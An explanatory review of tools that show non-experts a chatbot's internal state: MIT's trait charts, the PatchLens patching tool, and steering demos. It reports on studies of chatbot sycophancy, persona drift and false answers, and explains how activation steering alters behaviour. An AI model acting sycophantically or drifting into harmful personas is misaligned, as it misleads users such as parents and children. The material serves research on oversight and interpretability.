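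Viégas and Wattenberg hope that dashboards will eventually lead to safety standards, as speedometers work with speed limits. Speed limits make sense because higher speeds cause worse crashes, but a dashboard reading of "upper class, 85%" has no comparable link to harm. Before setting a standard, a regulator would have to measure how the chatbot's answers change as the reading rises and decide which changes are unacceptable.

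## Showing people a chatbot's predicted behaviour

Unlike TalkTuner's panel, which describes the user, the wedge chart on the mother's screen describes the chatbot. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tested one version of the chart in 2025 and another in 2026, with 326 people in total. These two experiments provide most of the direct evidence on what non-experts conclude from a picture of a chatbot's internal state.

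### Reading the chart

The 2025 chart, which its designers call a sunburst, has room for sixteen wedges, two for each of eight traits. It has a green sector on the left, a red sector on the right with labels such as "toxic" and "sycophantic", and a grey sector at the bottom with labels such as "formal" and "funny". The wedges for a trait and its opposite never appear together. An empathy score of 0.3 produces an "empathetic" wedge at 30% of full length, and a score of −0.3 produces an "unempathetic" wedge of the same length. Pointing at a wedge shows its percentage, a short description and the name of its opposite.

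Karny and colleagues rejected a bar chart because people tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list. A ring has no top item, and its outline gives an overall impression before anyone reads a number. The colours add to that impression, and the designers had to decide which behaviours to colour red. The 2026 version colours "Romantic" red, which would suit the mother of a fourteen-year-old but might not suit an adult who wants a romantic companion.

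In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, the current version of their follow-up study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) describe a chart of six traits that the software redraws after every turn. Below it, a "drift panel" shows the history of one trait, with a dot for each turn placed between the two opposite labels. Clicking an earlier dot brings back the chart from that turn and scrolls the chat to the matching message, so a parent could find the message after which the "romantic" score jumped. This version also replaces the scoring formula described earlier with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the activation and the trait vector.

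People may not watch a panel while they are chatting, so the software also sends alerts. After each turn, it finds the trait that has changed most since the previous turn, posts a "Behavioral Swing" message naming that trait, and makes the user's message, the dot and the wedge pulse. Because the largest change can be in either direction, a chatbot that became slightly more respectful could set off the same kind of alert as one that became toxic. A parent who saw an alert after almost every message might soon ignore them all.

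### What people expected before they saw a chart

In the first study, which Karny and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on user interfaces, 80 American adults each designed a chatbot to give emotional support in difficult times. They wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters, then predicted where the chatbot would fall on each of the eight traits, using a scale from 0 at one extreme to 10 at the other. After making their predictions, 42 of them saw the chart and the other 38 saw a list of trait definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the prompt.

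The "toxic" label never scored above zero for any chatbot, which left fifteen labels to analyse. For eleven of them, people's average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful, honest, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less serious, formal and sycophantic. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn calls this a blind spot. People weren't too optimistic about every trait, however, since they expected their chatbots to be less respectful than the scores indicated.

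The figure of eleven overstates the number of separate mistakes. "Funny" and "serious" are two ends of one scale, so a person who expects too much humour can be wrong about both. The same applies to the scales for formality and sycophancy. The two smallest differences, for "respectful" and "antisocial", would no longer be statistically significant after a strict correction for fifteen comparisons.

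People were better at judging relative levels than absolute amounts. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores on all fifteen labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Those whose prompts scored high on empathy generally expected a lot of it, so people had some idea which prompts would make a warmer chatbot.

The amount of a trait is very hard to predict, because a full-length wedge stands for the most extreme prompt Claude produced, which no participant had seen. Suppose the mother writes a caring prompt and predicts 9 out of 10 for empathy. The midpoint is 5, so this converts to 0.8. If the trait score is 0.5, she has overestimated empathy by 0.3, even though she may be right about how the chatbot will talk to her son. Karny and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their form had only five steps on each side of the midpoint, which may have made predictions look more extreme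 than they were, so people may be better calibrated than the study suggests.

The researchers didn't ask for new predictions after people had seen the chart, so the study shows how far people's expectations were from the scores, but not whether the chart brought them closer.

### More trust, but the same chatbots

At the end of the 2025 study, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who had not, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but their other results make this doubtful. The table converts their published test statistics into standard deviations.

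| | Chart group minus the other group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before seeing the chart | 0.29 | .193 |
| Change in trust during the study | 0.17 | .437 |
| Trust at the end | 0.46 | .042 |

The people who were about to see the chart already trusted their chatbots somewhat more, apparently by chance, so much of the final gap may have existed from the start. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Final trust was also the only one of seven questionnaire outcomes with a p-value below .05. If the chart had no effect and the seven outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about 30%.

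The chart had no detectable effect on the chatbots people made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. Chart viewers were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

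The result for sycophancy matters most for safety. People had expected less sycophancy than the scores indicated, so many would have seen a longer red wedge on the chart than they expected. A useful warning should have led at least some of them to rewrite their prompts, but the final chatbots in the chart group scored no lower for sycophancy than the others.

There are several possible reasons. Changing the prompt erased the conversation, and people had only ten minutes, which some said was too short. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, because most sensible prompts for emotional support produce an acceptable chatbot. Some people may also have looked at the chart without thinking about it. One participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, did notice from the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information. In the interview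 with MIT, Pataranutaporn concluded that transparency alone "is not enough".

### Following a chatbot through a conversation

The 2026 study measured what the first one had left out, using a new group of 246 American adults. Each person took part in two sessions, with a different chatbot in each. One chatbot's system prompt described a formal, compliant assistant, and the other's described a bold, independent character that would play any role. The researchers balanced the order in which people met the two chatbots.

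Each session began with the system prompt, which people had to uncover one sentence at a time. They predicted the chatbot's behaviour on six traits, each scored from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes about anything they liked, and then rated the same traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people still saw only a list of definitions, 85 saw a static chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw the updating chart with its drift panel and alerts. Everyone had the same amount of practice, so practice can't explain differences between the groups.

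To score each person, Karny and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the trait scores. They used the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ sum of (rating − trait score)² over the six traits ÷ 6 ]

A lower RMSE means closer agreement. Squaring the gaps gives extra weight to large ones. Someone who is 0.2 away from the score on five traits and 1 away on the sixth has an RMSE of √(1.2 / 6), or about 0.45, while the plain average of the six gaps is 0.33.

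In the first session, people's predictions had an average root-mean-square error of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play chatbot, measured against the system-prompt scores. After ten minutes of conversation, people gave new ratings, and the errors against the same scores rose to 0.63 and 0.71. Comparing the new ratings with the average score over the conversation gave a similar result. The researchers conclude that reading a chatbot's replies does not help people understand its behaviour.

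The charts brought people's estimates closer to the scores in the second session. The table compares the two chart groups, taken together, with the group that had no chart. Negative numbers mean the chart groups made smaller errors.

| When people gave the rating | Trait score used for comparison | Effect of any chart (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | System prompt | −0.49 |
| After the chat | System prompt | −0.34 |
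| After the chat | Last turn | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average of all turns | −0.36 |

These effects are modest. Judging by how much people's errors varied in the first session, an effect of −0.36 corresponds to a fall in RMSE of roughly 0.06, or a little over half a point on the form's −10 to +10 scale.

The updating chart did better than the static one on the comparison with the average score (d = −0.32), but not significantly better on the other two comparisons after the chat. That benefit was concentrated in the role-play chatbot. Karny and colleagues attribute this to its more changeable behaviour, which makes information about change more useful. In their simulations, however, a message written to bring out a trait moved the role-play chatbot's scores only slightly more than the assistant's (0.25 against 0.23 on average). Another explanation is that people's unaided ratings of the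 role-play chatbot were further from its scores, leaving more room for improvement.

People also rated how well they could predict the model's behaviour at the start and end of the study. Confidence rose by 0.41 points out of 7 among those who never saw a chart and did not rise in the chart groups. The researchers think the charts kept people from becoming overconfident. But the rise was only just significant (p = .046), and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

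Trust, like confidence, rose only in the group without a chart, by 0.27 points. In the 2025 study, the people with the chart had ended up more trusting. The two studies do not clearly show whether these displays raise or lower trust.

### The answer key is the chart

The researchers in the 2026 study used the same trait scores to draw the chart and to measure the accuracy of people's ratings. If those scores had been random numbers, people who saw the chart would still have come closer to them than people who didn't, and the researchers would have concluded that a meaningless chart improved calibration.

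The result shows that people without technical training could read the chart and that it influenced their ratings. Whether their ratings became more accurate depends on how well the scores track the chatbot's behaviour.

Some evidence suggests they do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of how developers train chatbots, describes using the activation at the end of a prompt to predict how strongly a model will show a trait in its next reply. The scores in the MIT studies also rise and fall with the trait levels that test prompts request. But the 2026 study did not compare the scores with independent ratings of the replies, and some of its results suggest that the two might not agree well.

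Karny and colleagues counted how often people at least chose the correct side of zero, such as "respectful" instead of "toxic". In the first session, people did so about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. People who had just spent ten minutes with a chatbot could probably tell whether it was respectful or toxic, so zero on the trait score may not be the point at which a reader stops seeing the chatbot as respectful. The fall in agreement after the chat may mean that people misjudged the replies, or that the replies gave them evidence about the chatbot's behaviour that the scores didn't capture.

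### Four participants

The paper briefly describes four participants, chosen because their ratings were unusually close to or far from the scores. One of them, P224, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" although its empathy score was negative throughout. P224 used the role-play chatbot with the updating chart, and asked for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator. On the sixth turn the empathy score dropped to −0.64, and the software flagged the swing. P224 had looked at the display but preferred to judge the chatbot from its replies.

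Karny and colleagues agree that the replies read as supportive on the surface, but they present P224 as someone who had the right information on the screen and disregarded it. P224's empathy rating of +1 was 1.38 above the average score. That difference produces an RMSE of √(1.38² / 6), or 0.56, even if the other five ratings matched perfectly. If independent readers had found the replies kind, the same rating would have counted as accurate.

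P234's rating may also have been reasonable. With the static chart and the assistant, P234 rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, at +0.5. This counted as a large error because the score was at or below −0.74, which the chart labels "honest", on 10 of 13 turns. But the assistant's system prompt told it always to obey the user, and a comprehension question checked that participants knew this.

P146's rating provides better support for the scores, because it was close to the updated score, which was hidden from the participant. The static chart put the assistant's empathy at +0.08, which is very slightly empathetic, but P146 found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The updated score had fallen to −0.65 midway through the conversation and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns.

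The empathy score fell after P146 changed the subject and asked about paying the maximum into a retirement account. The fourth participant, P229, asked about national politics and retirement savings, and the score averaged −0.46. The researchers had built the "unempathetic" end of the scale partly from an instruction to focus "only on facts" and dismiss the user's emotions. A plain answer about retirement savings is mostly facts, so it may score low even if nobody would call it cold.

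Other work has found that similar readings vary with the topic of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far three models moved from their usual assistant character during long conversations. They drifted most often in conversations about therapy or philosophy and generally stayed stable in those about coding. That study used a different direction from the MIT empathy vector, and the changes it detected may well have been real changes in behaviour. But a parent would need to know what kind of change had triggered an alert. If the boy asked for help with his chemistry homework, a "Behavioral Swing" towards "unempathetic" might mean only that the chatbot had started explaining chemistry.

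Researchers could test this by writing a warm reply and a cold one to each of many questions, some emotional and some practical. The score measures something close to empathy if it mostly separates warm replies from cold ones, but the label is wrong if it mostly separates replies to emotional questions from replies to practical ones.

### Does judging a whole conversation prevent copying?

Karny and colleagues argue that people could not simply copy their answers from the chart. The final form asked about the whole conversation, and no single chart showed the average over all its turns, so people had to combine what they had seen at different moments. The researchers call this an "inherently integrative judgment".

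This does not apply to the ratings before the chat. People in the chart groups gave these ratings with the chart beside the form, and the researchers checked their answers against the same numbers the chart displayed. Participants did not need to integrate information, and this comparison showed the largest of the four improvements in agreement with the scores (−0.49).

The reply is more persuasive for the ratings after the chat. If people with the updating chart had copied the last set of wedges, they should have beaten the static group most clearly on the comparison with the last turn, but they beat it significantly only on the comparison with the average. This evidence is fairly weak, because last-turn and average scores overlap and a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect.

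A person can also work out an average without reading the conversation. The drift panel shows a trait's score at every turn as a row of dots, and the middle of the row is a good estimate of the average. P229, whose ratings were closer to the scores than most participants' were, described comparing the percentages throughout the conversation and noting which questions changed them most. P229 was certainly integrating information, but that information was readings from the chart.

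The design of the form probably encouraged this. It appeared inside the chat interface, with the chart in the left-hand panel, and its instructions were to "rate the activation level" of each trait. Someone with a chart of activation levels could reasonably think they were supposed to report its numbers. People with the updating chart also reported referring to it more when rating the traits than people with the static chart did (d = 0.46).

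The charts did not help people choose the correct side of zero, which counts against wholesale copying, because anyone who copied the final wedges would have got this right. People may instead have learned from the charts that scores are usually moderate, and so given less extreme ratings. If a trait's score is −0.2, a rating of +0.8 is 1.0 away and a rating of +0.2 is only 0.4 away, but both are on the wrong side of zero. Making every rating less extreme in this way would reduce the RMSE without any better understanding of the chatbot.

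Showing some participants the chart from another person's conversation would help separate these explanations. If their ratings followed the swapped scores, the participants would be relying on the display. If the ratings matched the chatbot's replies instead, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

### An independent yardstick

To find out whether P224 or the score was mistaken, the researchers could ask people who had not seen the charts to rate the replies.

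*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared trait profiles calculated from the dialogue of 256 fictional characters with people's ratings of the same characters, across 195 pairs of opposite traits. The profiles usually agreed with people's ratings to some extent, with a positive correlation for 93% of characters and a median of 0.40. But some profiles were badly wrong, such as Little John's from *Robin Hood*, which had a correlation of −0.51. These figures can't be transferred to the MIT charts, because rating a fictional character is different from rating a chatbot's behaviour, but they give a sense of how loose the agreement might be.

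Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper than recruiting readers, but it could give false reassurance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of what they wrote. On one trait related to helpfulness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. The questionnaire passed all the standard tests of internal consistency, so a measure can be reliable without matching what people observe.

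Pataranutaporn tells MIT that displays like these could become as common as nutrition labels. A laboratory can check a nutrition label by measuring the sugar in the food. People could check a trait chart in a similar way by rating the chatbot's replies, though their ratings of empathy would vary more than laboratory measurements of sugar.

### No safe and unsafe chatbots to compare

Neither study asked people to tell safe chatbots from unsafe ones. In the 2025 study, each person designed and judged their own supportive chatbot, and none of these scored as toxic. In the 2026 study, everyone met the same two characters, and the researchers did not class either as safe or unsafe. Without a rate at which people approved unsafe chatbots, we cannot calculate d′ from either study.

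More accurate trait ratings would not fully solve this, because a mother could correctly rate a chatbot as highly empathetic and still not know whether it was safe for her son. The participants also could not reject a chatbot, stop a conversation to protect somebody, or choose between two chatbots for a child. Karny and colleagues propose harder tasks for future studies, such as asking people to avoid a particular dangerous trait or to repair a chatbot with a problematic personality. Those tasks would come closer to a safety judgement, provided somebody identified the chatbots' faults from their replies rather than their trait scores.

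They also want to study vulnerable groups, including adolescents, because safeguards that work for the average user may fail them. Participants were 42 on average in the first study and 40 in the second, and they talked to each chatbot for about ten minutes, whereas a fourteen-year-old might talk to the same chatbot for months.

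## Letting non-experts test and change the model's internals

Someone looking at an MIT chart can't test its scores. If the mother doubts the "empathetic" wedge, she can't alter the chatbot's internal state to see whether its replies become colder. TalkTuner's controls allow this kind of test for a chatbot's guesses about its user. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a website that goes further, letting people without training in machine learning run two research methods, the logit lens and activation patching, on large open models with their own sentences.

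### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a language model compares its last-layer activation with a row of numbers for every token it knows, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

score of a token = a·u

probability of a token = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens)

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and the token's row in the output matrix. The logit lens does the same calculation with activations from earlier layers, as if the model had to answer before it had finished. Suppose a model had only two tokens, "Paris" with the row (1, 0.5) and "Rome" with the row (0.5, 1). The activation (6, 2) would score 7 for Paris and 5 for Rome, which gives Paris a probability of 88%.

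PatchLens displays the results as a grid, with a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the most likely token, and clicking it shows the top ten. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 lists "France" first and "Paris" third.

The next word is "is", so the model isn't about to write "France" at that point. The lens only shows which words the activation most resembles. Later layers may overwrite that information, and the model may rely on other information that doesn't resemble any word.

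A newer related method, the Jacobian lens, has to be prepared separately for each model. Neuronpedia hosts a public version with an example in which the model Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any steps, and the lens lists "spiders" first.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which tests whether a model uses the information in an activation, takes three runs:

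1. The model processes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the software saves its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. The model processes a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and answers "Rome".
3. The model processes the target prompt again, but the software replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer.

In PatchLens, the user does the third step by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the user drops the "Tower" cell on the last one, "um". Using the layer-20 activation changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

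This result shows that the activation carried enough information to change the answer in that sentence. It doesn't show that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 20, because an activation there already reflects what earlier layers computed, and a patch at another layer might have had the same effect. It also doesn't show that the same position matters for other landmarks. Researchers usually repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

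A patch can also reveal only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example with the Louvre. Both prompts are in English and about a location, so swapping activations between them can't show how the model recognises either fact.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot suggests talking to an adult only if it detects that the user is both young and distressed. Copying the "young" activation into an adult's conversation about chemistry would have no effect, because the chatbot detects no distress. A parent might wrongly conclude that the chatbot ignores age.

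Now suppose that either signal is enough to trigger the advice. Removing the "young" activation from a distressed teenager's conversation would also have no effect, because the distress would still trigger it. Some models have backup components that take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An unchanged answer therefore may not mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, although Lincroft and colleagues write that it does.

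### A workshop with philosophy students

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked in a programming notebook and then investigated questions of their own. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result hints at a stereotype, but the student was "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions about the model from it. Another student generated more variations of a prompt than they could read.

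Some students became more confident in explaining how models produce text, while others became less confident. One with a computer science background reported understanding "a lot less" than before. Lincroft and colleagues see the drop in confidence as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations. These students had also started out the most confident, and people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down, so some of the change may have been a statistical effect.

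Several students said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the instructors, not because of anything in its output. A parent using a similar tool at home would have no instructor to rely on.

### Five obstacles for beginners

Lincroft and colleagues identified five problems in adapting these methods, based on the workshop and earlier research. One is that activations have no readable form, and most of the students were unfamiliar with heatmaps, the usual substitute. PatchLens therefore fills its grid with words.

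Besides running the method, a non-expert who tries patching has to choose two sentences that differ in one respect and lead to different, predictable next tokens. Most ordinary sentences don't meet these conditions, and even a stray space at the end can change the result.

Beginners also can't tell an informative null result from a broken tool. If a patch leaves "Rome" unchanged, a researcher learns from the result and tries another position, but a beginner may think they dragged the wrong cell. In a pilot with ten more philosophy students, two lost confidence in PatchLens after a bug involving stray spaces produced misleading output.

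A fourth problem is that users can't tell from a result alone how much evidence supports it. The word "Paris" looks the same whether it comes from one lucky patch or from a pattern that holds across a thousand prompts. Researchers know that a single patch can establish little, but beginners have to learn this from a caption. PatchLens puts its explanations next to the results, because people may forget a warning they read earlier.

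Finally, the model in the tool differs from the chatbots people know. An open model may lack the system prompt, memory and web search of a commercial product. Something the mother learned about Llama might not apply to the app on her son's phone, even if the app uses Llama.

The main remedy for failed experiments is a guided activity with pre-checked prompts. This spares beginners a confusing start, but they see the method succeed more often than a researcher would.

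### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used tool for teaching people how language models are built. *Transformer Explainer* runs the small model GPT-2 in a web browser and shows how text flows through it. Users can type their own text, open each component to see the calculations, and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

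Cho and colleagues studied 90 people who said they knew little about generative AI. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of quiz questions correctly, significantly more than those who read a blog post or watched a video. The video group scored lower than the tool group but rated their understanding about as highly. This suggests that a clear presentation can make people overestimate their understanding.

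For the PatchLens trial, 61 people with no formal background in AI used one of the two tools and then took a 13-question test.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 | δ = −0.38 (−0.61 to −0.12) |
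| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 | |

The test scores don't show that Transformer Explainer taught people more, because the interval includes zero, or that the tools are equally good. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose a difference too small to matter, such as one question, and then find that the whole interval fell within that margin. The interval extends to almost three questions in Transformer Explainer's favour, but it makes a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question unlikely.

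Several details of the study could have affected the gap. One question used the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer covers and the PatchLens activity doesn't, and removing that question reduced the gap to 0.91 out of 12. Including six people the researchers had excluded reduced the original gap to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group also began with more interest in AI. The researchers didn't test anyone beforehand or include a group without a tool, so the trial can't show how much people learned from either tool.

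Of the four experience ratings, only mental demand clearly differed between the tools (δ = −0.38). In a random pairing of one user from each tool, the PatchLens user would be 38 percentage points more likely to report lower demand than higher demand. PatchLens users complained more about operating the interface, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". This could mean that the user made a mistake, the tool failed, or the patch correctly showed no effect.

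PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users differed most in how many wrote their own prompts, partly because of how the tools are set up. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its activity invites people to try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Still, PatchLens users did more than the minimum. Three people saw a prompt about a favourite colour they had supposedly mentioned earlier and adapted it to test the model's memory. One asked for their mother's name. Most users followed patterns from the activity, so an activity about safety could perhaps teach parents useful ones, such as asking the same question as a child and as an adult.

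### Guided and free exploration

Lincroft and colleagues argue that beginners need guidance before they explore alone. They cite de Jong and van Joolingen's 1998 review of learning with simulations, and say a more recent experiment found the same for language models.

The experiment in *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) doesn't really support the claim. It assigned 605 people to an interactive article, a static version of it, or no tutorial. Scores improved after the interactive articles on fairness, diversity and data, but scores on language models fell in all three groups. Since the group with no tutorial also did worse, the second set of questions may have been harder. The study also didn't compare guided exploration with free exploration.

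Overall, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups' final scores after accounting for first-test scores. How much people clicked and adjusted was also a poor guide to how much they learned, so people can be active without learning much.

Cho and colleagues added step-by-step cards to Transformer Explainer after early users asked for more help, but they didn't test the final version without the cards. The PatchLens trial had no unguided group either. Guidance probably makes sense for beginners, but these studies don't show how much it helps with language models.

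### Steering demonstrations

Most people who have changed a model's internals have probably done so by steering, which requires less preparation than patching. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with one feature turned up. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the chatbot brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most questions. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

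Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" and said that being able to make it increased the company's confidence that it was beginning to understand such models. The demonstration showed that changing this feature made the chatbot keep bringing up a bridge, but it didn't show whether changing other features would have equally predictable effects.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, and found that many had effects their labels did not suggest. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced all nine types of bias in the test. Very strong steering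 in either direction made the model less accurate at general knowledge questions.

People can now try this with many more features. Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how to find a feature by its label, set its strength with a slider, and compare normal and steered replies side by side. In a public demonstration more closely related to safety, Lu et al. (2026), in *Assistant Axis*, let visitors compare an ordinary Llama model with one whose activations the software keeps within an assistant-like range. Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. The prepared examples make the difference easy to see, but they can't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

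Users do notice some side effects. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 experienced users of AI writing tools revised text with sliders that changed the model's activations. They found the sliders less mentally demanding than written instructions and felt about equally successful with both. They generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, but were less sure that the sliders had no other effects. Thirteen used a view that highlighted the differences between drafts. Such a view could also help a parent compare a chatbot's replies before and after steering.

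### Commercial products in 2026

In June 2026 the company Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chatbot with a panel that lists the concepts behind each part of a reply. Users can amplify or suppress a concept. The panel also shows the training texts most similar to each reply, although similarity alone doesn't prove that a text influenced the reply.

In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) demonstrated suppression by asking a chatbot to describe a computer scientist. The first description assumed a man. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the chatbot gave a gender-neutral description, and they concluded that they could have more confidence in its ability to support hiring.

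This is a safety judgement based on one edited answer. A model that no longer writes "he" could still rank women's applications lower. To test for this, Plant and Guo could have given the model many pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's or woman's name, before and after the edit. They would also have needed to check for new problems, since Anthropic's tests found that steering one kind of bias can affect another. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which introduces the underlying model, claims more broadly that steering concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples.

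Another company, Goodfire, has moved away from public access. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface for exploring and steering a Llama model, but a notice from February 2026 announces the interface's retirement. The company now offers Silico, on request, to teams that train models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes a Silico "health check" that looks for technical faults such as undertraining. The results wouldn't tell a parent whether a chatbot gives good advice.

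### Could hands-on testing improve safety judgements?

The PatchLens trial measured knowledge, and only a few of its questions bear on safety. One tested whether people knew that when a chatbot says it is "99% sure", the figure is generated text, not a measured probability. Another tested whether they knew that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also generated text. A parent who understands this should be less persuaded by a chatbot's assurances about its answers. These two questions made up one of the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest.

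Better knowledge may not lead to better decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them reject more of its correct ones. People became stricter without getting better at telling good advice from bad. However, Lincroft and colleagues also cite a study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop improved how accurately students judged a chatbot's answers.

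Steering could also mislead parents about risk. With a strong enough push towards toxicity, even a well-behaved chatbot might write something vile, and a parent might reject the chatbot for behaviour that would never occur in normal use. Turning the toxicity down could falsely reassure parents if the app their child uses doesn't include that change.

With any method, a small number of tests can easily miss a rare problem. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to one in a hundred messages from distressed teenagers, ten test messages will miss this about 90% of the time. Patching and steering take longer than sending a message, so a parent with half an hour would probably learn more by asking the actual app many difficult questions. Experts with more time and access to the model could use patching and steering to look for causes that ordinary conversations don't reveal.

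To find out whether steering helps non-experts, researchers could give parents equal time to test safe and unsafe chatbots. Half would only talk to the chatbots, and the other half could also steer them. If steering helps, the second group should be better at telling safe chatbots from unsafe ones, as measured by d′.

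## How detail, colour and uncertainty change the judgement

Two designers could use the same activations to make displays that lead the mother to opposite decisions. One might show a single green light, and the other a ring of wedges with a long red one for sycophancy. Studies of displays of model internals have tested very few of these design choices. The MIT experiments compared a static chart with an updating one, but didn't vary the colours or try a single overall score. Most of the evidence comes from studies of other material, such as price predictions, chatbots' answers and medical test results. These studies show which choices can affect people's judgements, but the effects may be larger or smaller for a trait chart.

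### One overall score or several

Suppose a designer wants to combine three harmful-trait scores into one number. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Sycophancy | Toxicity | Hallucination | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot B | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

A and B have the same average, although B's sycophancy score is close to the highest the researchers could produce. Counting sycophancy twice would raise B's overall score to 0.60 and leave A's at 0.48. Using each chatbot's highest score would also separate them, but a chatbot with one bad trait would then look the same as one with three.

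Each formula includes a decision about which harms matter most, and a parent who sees only the total can't tell what the designer decided. An average also treats equal scores as equally worrying, which the MIT scale doesn't justify.

Separate scores let the mother give most weight to the trait that worries her. They also give her more to read, and extra information can make people worse at noticing mistakes.

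### Few inputs or many, visible or hidden

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. They used a model that estimated apartment prices in New York and was far simpler than a chatbot. It multiplied each figure about an apartment by a fixed amount and added the results, so each bathroom added $350,000 to the estimate and each square foot added $1,000.

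Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model that used two of them, and others had one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the model's multipliers, and the other half had a black box. The two models gave the same estimate for every apartment but one, so differences in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would estimate for an apartment, saw its estimate, and then gave their own. Those who could see the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. They were slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they followed it no more closely. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

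The researchers then showed people an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of whether a buyer would want them. People who could see the multipliers corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The invented apartment had no true price, but the researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For the real apartment, people who saw the multipliers gave prices further from the actual price than people who didn't, and people with no model did better than people who had one.

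| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Did visible multipliers weaken correction of the three-bathroom estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were ten times lower | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

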